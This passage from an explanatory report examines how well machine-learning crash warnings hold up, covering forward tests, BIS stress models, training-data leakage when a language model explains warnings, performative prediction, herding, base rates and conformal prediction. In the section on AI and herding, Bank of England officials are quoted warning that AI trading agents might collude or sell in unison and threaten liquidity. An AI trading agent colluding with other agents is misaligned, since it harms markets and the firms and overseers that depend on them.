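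An earlier forward test, by Holopainen and Sarlin, also favoured machine learning. Beutel and colleagues, who started their forecasts at the same date, suspect that differences in the training data explain why their own test disagreed. In the earlier study, more than 95% of the pre-crisis quarters came after the first forecast, so the models initially learned from very few cases. In Beutel and colleagues' longer record, nearly 60% came before it.

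Bluwstein and colleagues also used a dataset with more crises, 49 in all, and different inputs. Two of their best predictors were global credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates), neither of which Beutel and colleagues used. Running both sets of models on both datasets, with the same forward split, would show how much each difference matters.

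*Answering the Queen* conflicts less with Beutel and colleagues' findings than it first appears to. At least 21 of its 26 models are forms of logit, and the strongest warning in France came from a logit using mainly housing, credit and investment data. The paper's success is evidence for combining simple models, but provides little evidence on whether random forests beat logit.

### Forecasting market stress at the BIS

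Market stress occurs more often than banking crises, and two BIS studies from 2025 tested machine learning on it. *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* trains each model on 84 months of data, forecasts percentiles of stress up to twelve months ahead, then moves the 84-month window forward and repeats the process. A forecast of the 90th percentile should be higher than the outcome 90% of the time, so the error measure, quantile loss, penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

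A regression with 44 predictors fitted the past better than an autoregression, which uses only earlier values of the stress indices. Out of sample the larger regression did worse, with an 18% higher loss for Treasuries at twelve months. Random forests did better with the same predictors, but their 27% gain over the autoregression was only for the 90th percentile of currency-market stress three months ahead. They also did significantly better than the autoregression in money markets at horizons of two months or more. They had no significant advantage for Treasuries, and Gelos notes that they were particularly weak at longer horizons. These results are good evidence that some stress is forecastable, but a model that works in one market may not work in another.

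Aquilina and colleagues forecast a narrower measure of stress, the variability of a gap between currency prices. The price of euros in yen should equal the price of euros in dollars multiplied by the price of dollars in yen. Traders normally close any gap within seconds, so large and variable gaps suggest that the market isn't working properly. The forecasts came from the neural network that Gelos described, which learned from data up to 2020 and later signalled the banking turmoil of March 2023. It is a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier inputs, and it uses more than 100 daily variables.

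Despite that success, the network predicted levels poorly. Its average error was somewhat larger than a simple autoregression's, both over the whole test period and on ten dates of market stress. One likely reason is that the market had changed. The gap's daily standard deviation averaged 0.014 in the training period and 0.0087 afterwards.

Aquilina and colleagues put more weight on whether the forecasts moved with the outcome. A regression of the outcome on the forecast explained 53% of the outcome's variation, with a slope of 0.47. A slope below one means the forecasts exaggerated the changes, so a rise of 0.002 in the forecast went with an average rise of about 0.0009 in the outcome. This is evidence of a useful signal, but a user would have needed to know the slope in advance to correct the forecasts, and the researchers estimated it from the test period. The correlation was about the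 same when they shifted one series relative to the other by up to 70 days, so the signal's timing was imprecise.

The network failed to forecast the Covid stress even though that episode was in its training data. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests the network hadn't memorized the episode. A model as flexible as Beutel and colleagues' random forest might have memorized March 2020 and appeared to predict it.

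### When a language model already knows the outcome

Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't prevent leaks from the future in a large language model, because the text it was trained on already includes news and research about past crises. If someone asks a model in 2026 to forecast from the news of July 2008, its training text may include thousands of accounts of what happened that September. Even without recalling the event explicitly, the model can use what it learned about which subjects later mattered to pick the right story out of hundreds, and give a plausible reason based only on the articles supplied.

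Aquilina and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to explain their network's warnings. They gave it about 1,000 news articles from the first half of July 2023 and the names of the market variables to which the network had given unusual weight. They then asked for the three developments a supervisor should watch. The first item on the list related to the "Treasury tantrum" of October 2023, when US government bond yields rose sharply.

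Aquilina and colleagues wrote that they chose this model because its training data went only up to early 2023, and Gelos repeated the claim in November 2025. But Google's documentation lists the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, 15 months after the episode. By then the tantrum had a name and researchers had written about it, including in a Federal Reserve note from September 2024 that Aquilina and colleagues cite. They instructed the model to use only the attached articles, which may limit the facts it reports but can't remove what it has learned about which facts mattered. The exercise shows that a model can summarize relevant news, but it isn't an out-of-sample test of foresight.

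The same paper describes a test on the market turmoil of 5 August 2024. A language model listed three risks based on the news of 1 August. The second was that a stronger yen could force investors to unwind trades funded with borrowed yen, which is what happened. Even if the model's training had ended before August, the result would be hard to evaluate, because the prompt asked for three risks and the model would have listed three on a quiet day too. Measuring false alarms would require running the same prompt on many ordinary days.

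A forward test of a language model has to use events from after its training cutoff, and the model must have no access to later web pages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tariff shock of April 2025 and the fall of November 2026 would qualify. But each newer model has a later cutoff, so some of those events may be in its training data. Researchers could instead train a series of models on text that ends at successive dates, much as Rahimikia and colleagues did with share returns. That would allow tests on older crises, but it would require training many models, and the earliest would have much less text to train on.

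## When traders and authorities respond to the forecast

A backtest replays a history in which nobody was using the model. Once people act on its forecasts, their actions can change the prices it forecasts, and even a strictly forward test does not measure this effect. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) contrasts markets with the weather, which forecasts do not affect. If enough investors believe a forecast of a crash, they sell, and their selling moves prices.

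Danielsson and Shin also compare roulette with poker. A roulette player can estimate the odds from past spins because other players' bets don't affect the wheel, whereas the outcome in poker depends on what the other players do. Danielsson and Shin think treating a market like roulette does little harm in normal times but fails in a crisis, when short-run price changes depend on how other traders react.

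Traders and authorities can undermine a crash forecast by responding to it. Traders who sell on a known signal can bring the fall forward or make the signal disappear. An authority can prevent the predicted crash. Firms with similar models can also cause a fall by selling together.

### Selling on a known signal

Suppose a signal that appears on Monday evening has always been followed by a fall in the price from 100 to 90 on Friday. Once traders know this, they sell on Tuesday morning until the price is 90. The fall comes three days early, and nothing happens on Friday. If some traders then learn to predict the signal, they sell before it appears, so the warning comes after the fall.

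Trading has less effect on an uncertain signal, which can stop being profitable and still contain information about risk. Suppose the signal means a 30% chance that the price drops to 90 by Friday and a 70% chance that it stays at 100. The expected price is 97, so traders sell until the price reaches 97, at which point nobody can profit from the signal on average. The price still has a 30% chance of dropping to 90, but that drop is now 7.2% instead of 10%. If the crash label requires a fall of 5%, the signal is as good a warning as before. If the label requires 8%, the signal will seem to have stopped working.

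Most of the evidence concerns profits. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 signals, such as a company's size or recent share-price gains, from 80 studies. For each signal, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. This earned an average of 0.58% a month over the periods the original studies covered. Compared with that average, the return was 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

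A signal researchers found by luck should fade as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone trades on it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline in returns as the most that luck can explain, and attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications. After publication, trading in the relevant stocks increased and short sellers shifted towards the predicted losers. The signals with the highest original returns declined most, but this is weaker evidence that investors learned from the publications, because the luckiest results would also decline most. The study covers only signals that compare one stock with another, so its evidence on warnings of market-wide crashes is indirect.

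Brogaard and Zareei (2022), in *Machine Learning and the Stock Market*, used machine-learning algorithms to search past prices for trading rules. They found rules that were profitable out of sample, but the profits declined over time, which they interpret as markets becoming more efficient. Competition among traders to exploit such patterns would be expected to reduce profits in this way, but structural breaks with other causes can also make a rule stop working.

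### When a prevented crash counts as a false alarm

Suppose a model gives an alarm in 20 of 100 quarters. If nobody intervenes, a crash follows 10 of those 20 quarters and 2 of the other 80. Now suppose a central bank acts on every alarm and prevents 8 of the 10 crashes.

| Measure | Nobody acts | Central bank acts |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by a crash | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Hit rate | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
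| False-alarm rate | 10 of 88 (11%) | 18 of 96 (19%) |

The model raises the same alarms in both columns. An analyst who sees only the right-hand column might abandon the model, and the crashes would return. Retraining the model could do similar damage, because the new training data would label eight dangerous quarters as safe. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" when predictions lead to interventions that change the outcome.

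To tell a prevented crash from an ordinary false alarm, an analyst needs a record of what the authority did after each alarm, and ideally some similar alarms after which it did nothing. Crises are rare, so there are few such cases to compare. Without that evidence, anyone defending a failed model could claim that somebody prevented the crash.

Authorities sometimes intervene to stop falling prices from causing more selling. Danielsson and Shin describe a British rule that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Regulators suspended it for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and relaxed it again in 2002, so that insurers would not have to sell shares into a falling market. This may have prevented larger falls, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Successful warnings can look like false alarms, but these episodes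 are not examples of that, because the regulators were reacting to markets that had already fallen rather than to a model's alarm.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued more generally in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a change in policy changes the coefficients of an economic model. The coefficients summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on how people expect the authorities to behave. Lucas was mainly criticizing models in which governments could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

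The same problem can affect a crash model. Suppose that under the old policy, share prices fell by an average of 6% after a one-point rise in banks' borrowing costs. The central bank then announces that it will lend freely whenever those costs jump. Investors who trust the announcement have less reason to sell. Prices now fall by an average of only 1% after the same rise, but a regression fitted to the old data still forecasts a 6% fall.

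Lucas wrote the coefficients as a function, θ(λ), where λ describes the policy. To forecast outcomes under a new policy, an analyst must estimate how θ changes with λ, which usually requires data from several policies. This is very difficult for crashes, because only one or two crashes may have occurred under each policy.

Lucas thought his argument was fundamental for comparing policies but only occasionally important for short-term forecasts. Forecasters were already getting good results by adjusting their equations after recent errors, much as models with drifting coefficients do. He gave a temporary tax surcharge as an exception, because people change how much of their income they spend as soon as the government announces it. Emergency measures in a market crisis are probably similar, since authorities announce them suddenly and want an immediate reaction. Lucas also expected people's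 responses to be more predictable under clearly announced rules than when officials decide case by case.

### When retraining settles down

A forecast can also influence the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. A developer who keeps retraining therefore fits each new model to data that the previous one helped to produce. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data that result from its use gives the same model again.

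Suppose a model publishes one number, the probability of a crash in the coming year. Without a warning, the true probability is 30%. An authority reacts more strongly to higher forecasts, so

actual probability = 30% − s × forecast

where s is the strength of the reaction and the probability can't fall below zero. With plenty of data, a model that minimizes squared error will set its next forecast equal to the latest actual probability.

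| Round | Forecast, s = 0.5 | Actual, s = 0.5 | Forecast, s = 1.5 | Actual, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.8% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 20.6% | 0% | 30% |

With the weaker reaction, the forecasts settle at 20%, which matches the actual probability of a crash. With the stronger one, a high forecast prevents every crash, the retrained model stops predicting them, and the crashes return, in a cycle that never ends. A forecast of 12% would be stable, but retraining doesn't reach it.

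Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters, γ is the least the error measure curves upward as the parameters change, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the error measure's slope can change. For squared error in this example, γ/β is 1, so the forecasts settle whenever s is below 1.

Above that limit, retraining may or may not settle on a stable forecast. Suppose warnings frighten investors, so that the actual probability of a crash is 10% plus 1.2 times the forecast. If the model starts with a forecast of 10%, retraining raises it to 22%, then 36%, and eventually to 100%, where it stays. The forecast is then correct, but only because people believe it. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes market risk similarly, as the point where the risk people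 perceive matches the risk their reactions produce.

A stable model can be less accurate than another model. When s is 0.5, the stable forecast is 20%, but a forecast of 27.5% has the smallest average squared error. Forecasting 27.5% lowers the actual probability of a crash to about 16%. Rarer crashes are easier to predict, so the error is 0.149 instead of 0.160, even though the forecast overstates the risk. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the stable and most accurate models are close together when reactions are weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the most accurate one.

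The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. But traders learn, so they may respond differently to the tenth alarm than to the first. A crash model would need many years of data for each round of retraining, and the authorities might change their policy in the meantime. The theory explains why retraining may not fix a distribution shift that the model itself causes, but developers can't yet use it to determine whether a particular crash model will stabilize with repeated retraining.

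### When similar models sell together

Suppose ten funds each hold $10 billion of shares, and every $10 billion of sales lowers the market by one percentage point. A fund that uses a particular model sells half its shares once the market has fallen 2%. If only one fund uses the model, its sales turn a 2% fall into a 2.5% fall. If all ten use it, they sell $50 billion and the market falls 7%. Each fund built its model on data from before the others adopted it, so the data doesn't include that 7% fall. Setting the funds' thresholds at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on would have limited the damage, because the first fund's sales would not have triggered the next fund's.

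Something like this probably contributed to the crash of October 1987. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. Danielsson and Shin cite estimates that about $100 billion followed such programs, around 3% of the market's value. From 14 to 16 October the market fell about 10%. The programs called for $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only $4 billion, leaving about $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday the 19th, the day of the crash. This backlog was only about 0.25% of the market's value, so it can't explain the crash unless many others were selling too. Danielsson and Shin think that informal versions of the strategy, such as orders to sell below a set price, added to the selling.

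Imitation can also make a market fragile before prices start to fall. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bought high-yielding bonds and bet against similar bonds with lower yields. As banks and other funds copied these trades in the 1990s, the profits shrank, and calm markets encouraged everyone to borrow more. If a trade's return drops from 1% to 0.5%, a fund must raise its leverage from 10 to 20 times its capital to keep earning 10%. A 2% loss on its positions then costs 40% of its capital instead of 20%. Copying a known signal can therefore reduce its returns and leave many funds with the same highly leveraged positions. McLean and Pontiff found a related effect in shares, where a signal's returns became more correlated after publication with those of signals already published.

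In August 2007, this kind of crowding seems to have hurt funds that traded on statistical models. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they bought some stocks and bet against others so that movements of the whole market would largely cancel out. In the week of 6 August, several of the most successful had record losses, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, possibly to meet a demand for cash, and that its trades caused losses at funds with similar portfolios, which then sold as well.

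In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) reconstructed the episode from records of individual trades. Their simulated portfolios suggest that some funds began selling in July. A brief burst of selling followed on the morning of 1 August, and a longer one on 6 August from the market's opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying what others urgently need to sell seem to have withdrawn some of their capital, which made the losses worse. The strategies recovered strongly on 10 August, which fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

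Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative because they could not see the funds' positions and had to infer them from simulations. The losses were also concentrated in one type of fund, so this was not a market-wide crash. Still, the episode is good evidence that a portfolio's risk can depend on how many other funds hold similar positions, a danger that price histories can miss. An analyst quoted in the 2008 paper said the risk models had not allowed for quantitative funds "creating our own contagion".

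### AI and herding: measurements and concerns

Central banks now worry that AI could make this kind of crowding more common. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found little empirical evidence so far that AI makes markets move together in ways that affect outcomes (*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, 2025).

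This is only weak reassurance, because in the FSB's survey, which drew 28 responses, few authorities collected data on AI-related market correlations. Direct measures, such as how different firms' AI models interact, do not yet exist. The FSB suggests counting how many firms use the same pretrained models, but this would measure only the potential for herding. It also cites a study linking ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variability and trading costs. This suggests that some traders rely on ChatGPT, but not that it makes them all buy or sell at once.

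Officials' statements from 2026 are mostly about what could happen. In June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said such agents might collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee raised similar concerns in its November assessment (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was concerned about traders relying on a few AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*).

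These concerns are plausible because funds didn't need identical software to suffer from holding similar positions in August 2007. But regulators would need data on firms' models and trades to distinguish AI-driven herding from many traders reacting independently to the same news.

### Signals that trading may not remove

Some signals persist after they become known. McLean and Pontiff rejected the hypothesis that predictability vanished completely after publication. More of it survived in stocks that are hard to trade or have large price swings unrelated to the wider market, because exploiting a signal in these stocks is costly and risky. A signal may also persist if it identifies stocks that pay higher returns as compensation for risk, since publication doesn't make investors more willing to bear that risk.

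Slow warnings based on credit may keep working for a similar reason. Suppose rapid credit growth raises the chance of a crash within three years from 10% to 30%, and shares lose 40% in a crash and gain 30% otherwise. The expected return falls from 23% to 9%, so an investor who fully believes the warning may still hold shares. One who bets against the market will lose money seven times out of ten. Even when a crash comes, waiting for it can be expensive, as it was in the industry run-ups that Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied.

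There is little evidence, however, that credit signals keep working once they are well known. McLean and Pontiff did not study them, and there have been few banking crises since they became well known. The signals' good record in long historical datasets comes largely from periods when regulators were not using them as formal warnings. Even if investors do not act on these signals, regulators might restrict lending whenever credit grows quickly. This could prevent some crises, and the indicator would then appear to give more false alarms.

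Trading is less likely to invalidate forecasts of volatility. When investors sell because they expect volatility, their sales usually add to it, so the forecast tends to come true. But volatility may be higher than the model predicted if value-at-risk limits force many banks to sell at once.

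## How far to trust an automated crash warning

A user who sees an alarm needs to know how likely a crash is and whether that probability justifies the cost of acting. Suppose crashes begin in 1% of months, and a model gives an alarm before 70% of them but also in 10% of ordinary months. Over 1,000 months, it catches 7 of the 10 crashes and gives 99 false alarms in the 990 ordinary months. A crash therefore follows 7 of its 106 alarms, or 6.6%.

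Suppose also that cutting risk for a month costs 0.5% of the portfolio in trading costs and missed gains, and avoids a 25% loss if a crash comes. Cutting risk then pays on average when the probability of a crash is above 0.5/25, or 2%. Even though 93% of alarms are false, the investor should act on an alarm, because the probability of a crash after one is 7%.

Now the market enters a new regime, in which the hit rate drops to 40% and the false-alarm rate rises to 25%.

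| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes caught in 1,000 months | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False alarms in 1,000 months | 99 | about 248 |
| Chance of a crash after an alarm | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Chance of a crash without an alarm | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Average result of acting on an alarm | +1.15% | −0.10% |

After the change, the investor does better by ignoring the alarm, although it looks the same on the screen.

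Bayes' rule gives a quicker way to do the calculation:

odds of a crash after an alarm = odds before it × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds of a crash before the alarm are 1 to 99. The ratio in brackets is 7 before the change and 1.6 after it, and acting on the alarm pays only if the ratio is more than a threshold slightly above 2.

Users may notice the change because alarms become more frequent, rising from about 1.3 a year to 3. They should then see about six alarms in two years. If nothing had changed, six or more would occur in only 4% of two-year periods. But alarms could also become more frequent because the market has become more dangerous. If the base rate of crashes doubles to 2% at the same time, the chance of a crash after an alarm is 3.2%, and the alarm is still worth heeding.

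### What four successes out of four prove

The example assumes that the user knows the hit rate. In practice the developer estimates it from a few crashes. A model that caught four out of four has a measured hit rate of 100%, but a model with a true hit rate of 47% would also catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so at 95% confidence the record rules out only hit rates below 47%. To rule out hit rates below 70%, the model would have to catch nine crashes in a row. By the definition in the Dow study described earlier, there were four crashes between 1912 and 2000. At that rate, nine would take about 200 years.

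Detecting four out of four crashes also doesn't measure how often a model gives false alarms. That rate is easier to estimate because ordinary months are common. If a model gave 10 alarms in 100 ordinary months, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate would be about 5% to 18%. With a base rate of 1%, the pessimistic ends of the detection and false-alarm ranges imply a 2.6% chance of a crash after an alarm, and the optimistic ends imply 17%. All these figures assume that the months are independent and that nothing has changed since the test.

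### A signal seen six times in 155 years

Press reports often make a short record look long. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Could the stock market crash?* reported that the CAPE ratio of US shares had crossed 30 for only the sixth time in 155 years. CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years.

The 155 years contain only five earlier cases. Even if a crash followed each one, the true chance of a crash after the signal could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. The cases are also not independent if several come from the same long rise in prices.

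A crash warning means little without a deadline. Suppose falls of 20% come at random, once every six years on average. The chance of a fall beginning in the ten years after any given date would be 81%, and the chance of five useless signals in a row all seeming to succeed would be 35%. With a one-year deadline, the chance of five successes by luck would be about 1 in 12,000. CAPE passed 30 in mid-1997, almost three years before the market peaked, and the S&P 500 rose about 70% in between.

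The signal also missed crashes. CAPE was about 18 before the crash of October 1987 and about 27 when shares peaked in October 2007. A threshold of 25 would have caught the 2007 crash, but it would also have triggered warnings for years beforehand. High valuations may still be a reason to expect lower returns over the following decade, but that is different from predicting a crash.

Share prices rose after the September article, and Kiplinger's *S&P 500 Joins Nasdaq in All-Time-High Territory* reported a record on 6 October. A correction followed in November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported a close of 7,404.20 on 1 December, about 5% below the October peak. The signal was right if a correction counts as a crash, but it has not yet been right if a crash requires a 20% fall.

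### Which past cases count?

The base rate depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases the analyst treats as similar to the present. The next table applies the model from the first example to three possible base rates. The first comes from the four Dow crashes, and the last from the 12 falls in the S&P 500 that Brée and colleagues counted.

| Reference class | Crashes per month | Chance after an alarm, before the change | Chance after an alarm, after the change |
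|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, unbroken losses above 15%, 1912–2000 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Worked example | 1.0% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| S&P 500, falls above 15% within 12 weeks, 1950–2008 | 1.7% | 10.8% | 2.7% |

Before the change, the probability of a crash after an alarm is above the 2% break-even point with all three base rates. After the change, whether it is still above that point depends on the reference class used for the base rate. It also depends on the size of the loss, because the break-even point rises to 3.3% if the typical crash costs 15% instead of 25%.

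A narrower class of past episodes may resemble the present more closely, but it contains fewer cases. An analyst in November 2026 could have looked only at booms driven by a new technology and financed partly with debt. That leaves perhaps a handful of episodes, and people can disagree about which ones belong. The analyst can also count the same evidence twice by raising the base rate because valuations are high and then updating on a warning from a model that already uses valuations.

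In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate probabilities or estimate them from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where there is no valid group of similar cases. Tomorrow's volatility in an ordinary market is close to Knight's risk because thousands of past days are relevant, while the first crash after a structural break is closer to uncertainty.

Many decision theorists reply that people can't avoid probabilities by calling them unknowable, because an investor who ignores the alarm is acting as if the chance of a crash were below 2%. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make any particular number reliable. The investor can test the decision against a range of plausible rates. If acting is better at every rate in the range, the investor doesn't need the exact number. If the range includes the break-even point, as in the last column of the table,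 the model can't show whether acting is better.

### How calibration drifts

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. In the first example, a screen that displayed "6.6%" with each alarm would have been calibrated before the change but would have overstated the risk about fourfold afterwards.

The user would need many years to find out that the chance of a crash after each alarm had fallen from 6.6% to 1.6%. Rejecting the 6.6% figure at the 5% level would take 44 alarms without a crash, which is almost 15 years at three alarms a year. Even at the new rate, there is about a 50% chance that a crash would follow at least one of those 44 alarms, and the user would then have to wait longer.

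The model's own uncertainty may not reveal that the market has changed either. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) argues this for models that rank stocks.

Forecasts of daily losses are much easier to recalibrate because each day brings a new outcome. One method is conformal prediction, which puts a range around a forecast and sets its width from past errors. If 90% of past errors were below 2 points, the range is the forecast plus or minus 2 points. This range will contain the next outcome about 90% of the time if the errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, but that condition fails when the market changes.

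### What adaptive conformal inference guarantees

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a version that corrects itself. After each outcome, it updates the miss rate used to set the next range:

next α = current α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of each correction. (This α is unrelated to the coefficient in GARCH.) A lower α gives a wider range. With a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès' choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a day without a miss raises it by 0.0005, so it takes nine days without a miss to return α to its level before the miss.

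The long-run guarantee follows from simple addition. If α falls below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome can't miss and α rises again. The opposite happens if α goes above one. Since α stays between about zero and one, the corrections can never add up to much more than one in either direction. Over T days they add up to γ × T × (target − actual miss rate), so the actual miss rate must approach the target as T grows. Gibbs and Candès' exact limit, when α starts at the target, is

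|actual miss rate − target| ≤ (0.9 + γ)/(γT) = 181/T

This guarantee holds however the market behaves. But after one year of 250 trading days, it ensures only that the miss rate is within 72 percentage points of the target. The margin narrows to about 7 points after ten years and to one point after 72 years. The method usually does far better than this worst case.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the squared daily returns of 12 stocks, using GARCH forecasts refitted on the latest 1,250 days. They report that it did well on all 12, and they show results for four, chosen because a fixed miss rate had clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the fixed version failed during the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near its 90% target.

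These results are good evidence of accuracy over long periods, but they measure coverage (the share of outcomes inside the range) over 500 days at a time. If a crisis began with 20 straight misses and the other 480 days had the usual 10% miss rate, coverage over the 500 days would still be 86.4%. The range would widen slowly at first. Ten straight misses lower α only from 10% to 5.5%, which moves the range from the 90th to the 94.5th percentile of past errors, most of which still come from calmer days. α drops below zero only after 23 straight misses.

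### The days just after a break

Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, distinguishes two things a user might want from a forecast range. An auditor wants the miss rate over a finished quarter to be 10%, while a risk manager wants tomorrow's range to have a 90% chance of containing tomorrow's outcome. If 80% of days are calm, a range that never misses on those days and misses half the time on the rest has a 10% miss rate overall, which satisfies the auditor but is dangerous for the risk manager. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that standard value-at-risk tests also check the frequency of breaches after the event.

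A fixed range can fail badly after a break. When Australia's electricity market switched to five-minute settlement in October 2021, a range set beforehand to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 51.5% over the next 400 days. If users know the date of a break, they can discard the earlier errors and calculate the range from the new ones. Li proves that if the n errors since the break are independent, the expected gap between actual and intended coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case. In a simulation with a very large break, this method's average gap at the 50th forecast was 3.5 percentage points, against 5.2 for the best of five methods that were not given the date.

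The gains on real data were smaller. Li also restarted the adaptive method at nine announced breaks in power markets and at a central bank, and detected a gain at only one. The date of a stock-market break is rarely known, and tests may take years to detect the break. Even with a known date, collecting 50 daily forecasts takes ten weeks, and the worst of a crash may be over by then.

In *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, Schmitt (2026) tested several correction methods on a 1% value-at-risk limit for the US stock market from 2018 to 2024. The table shows how often losses exceeded the limit. The last two columns cover the fifth of days that followed the calmest markets and the fifth that followed the most volatile ones.

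| Basic model and correction | All days | Calmest fifth | Most volatile fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, adaptive method | 1.48% | 1.71% | 2.29% |
| Historical simulation, more weight on recent errors | 0.86% | 0.85% | 1.14% |
| Historical simulation, more weight on recent errors and similar markets | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.86% |
| GARCH, adaptive method | 1.14% | 2.85% | 0.29% |
| GARCH, more weight on recent errors | 0.86% | 2.28% | 0.57% |
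| GARCH, more weight on recent errors and similar markets | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.57% |

The adaptive method had more than twice the intended share of breaches in volatile markets when it was used with historical simulation, which reacts slowly. Schmitt explains that the adaptive method widens the limit only after breaches occur. But each fifth has only about 350 days, so 2.29% is eight breaches and 0.86% is three. The same pattern appeared across 16 stock portfolios, where the rates averaged 1.64% and 0.82%, though those portfolios fell in the same crises.

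GARCH had the opposite problem. It tracked volatility well enough to keep breaches rare in turbulent markets, but with the adaptive method it had about ten breaches in the calmest fifth, where three or four would be normal. A crash warning is meant to catch sudden losses after quiet periods, and correcting the average miss rate did not fix this problem. Protection also ties up capital. With historical simulation, the adaptive method raised the average limit from 3.4% to 4.6% of the portfolio, and the version that also used similar markets raised it to 5.2%.

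### What an error costs

An alarm can be reliable enough for one use but not for another. Suppose a fund has $1 billion invested and would lose $250 million in a crash. It could respond to an alarm with a $50,000 staff review. If one in 50 reviews held before a crash leads the fund to avoid the whole loss, each of those reviews saves an average of $5 million. A review is therefore worth its cost when the chance of a crash is above 1%.

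| Response to an alarm | Cost | Expected benefit if a crash comes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Automatic selling by one fund | $5 million | $250 million | 2% |
| Automatic selling alongside many other funds | $20 million | $250 million | 8% |

In the first example, an alarm implies a 6.6% chance of a crash before the change and a 1.6% chance after it. The review is worth holding in both cases, but automatic selling pays only before the change. If many funds sell on similar alarms, each gets worse prices, and selling doesn't pay even before the change. Automatic selling also gives people no chance to notice that an alarm came from a data error or a kind of market absent from the training data.

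Human reviewers stop attending to warnings after many false alarms. If only one in 200 reviews leads the fund to avoid a loss, the break-even probability rises to 4%, and review costs more than it saves after the change.

Regulators can require banks to build up a buffer of extra capital in good times and let them use it when losses arrive. In Britain, banks normally have a year to meet an increase, so a warning one month ahead is too late. A measure of vulnerability, such as rapid credit growth, is more useful because the regulator doesn't need to know when the crash will start. Setting the buffer too high makes lending somewhat more expensive for years, but setting it too low can contribute to bank failures, which is usually much worse. A regulator can therefore reasonably accept many false alarms.

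### What supervisors do with a warning

Central banks' published descriptions of these systems have people review the warnings. Gelos wants a tool that warns well in advance, raises few false alarms and, if possible, identifies the source of the trouble. In the BIS project on currency markets, an analyst still had to start the language model's news search by hand in late 2025.

Aquilina and colleagues say that a three-month lead gives supervisors time to investigate, talk to market participants and prepare contingency plans. They also argue that their network's forecasts are less volatile than simpler ones, so supervisors can be more confident in a warning and avoid "warning fatigue". But a smooth forecast can still be inaccurate, since one that never changed would be perfectly smooth and contain no information. A false-alarm rate, measured with a threshold fixed in advance, would be better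 evidence that supervisors can trust a warning.

Identifying the source of the stress is also hard. Gelos and Andreas Schrimpf, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), note that none of the network's inputs related directly to banks, where the stress of March 2023 began. They regard this as a strength, because the network gave a signal anyway. But a supervisor could not have used the network's input weights to trace the stress to banks. They present the models as monitoring aids and list overfitting and heavy computing needs among the limitations.

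### What model-risk rules require

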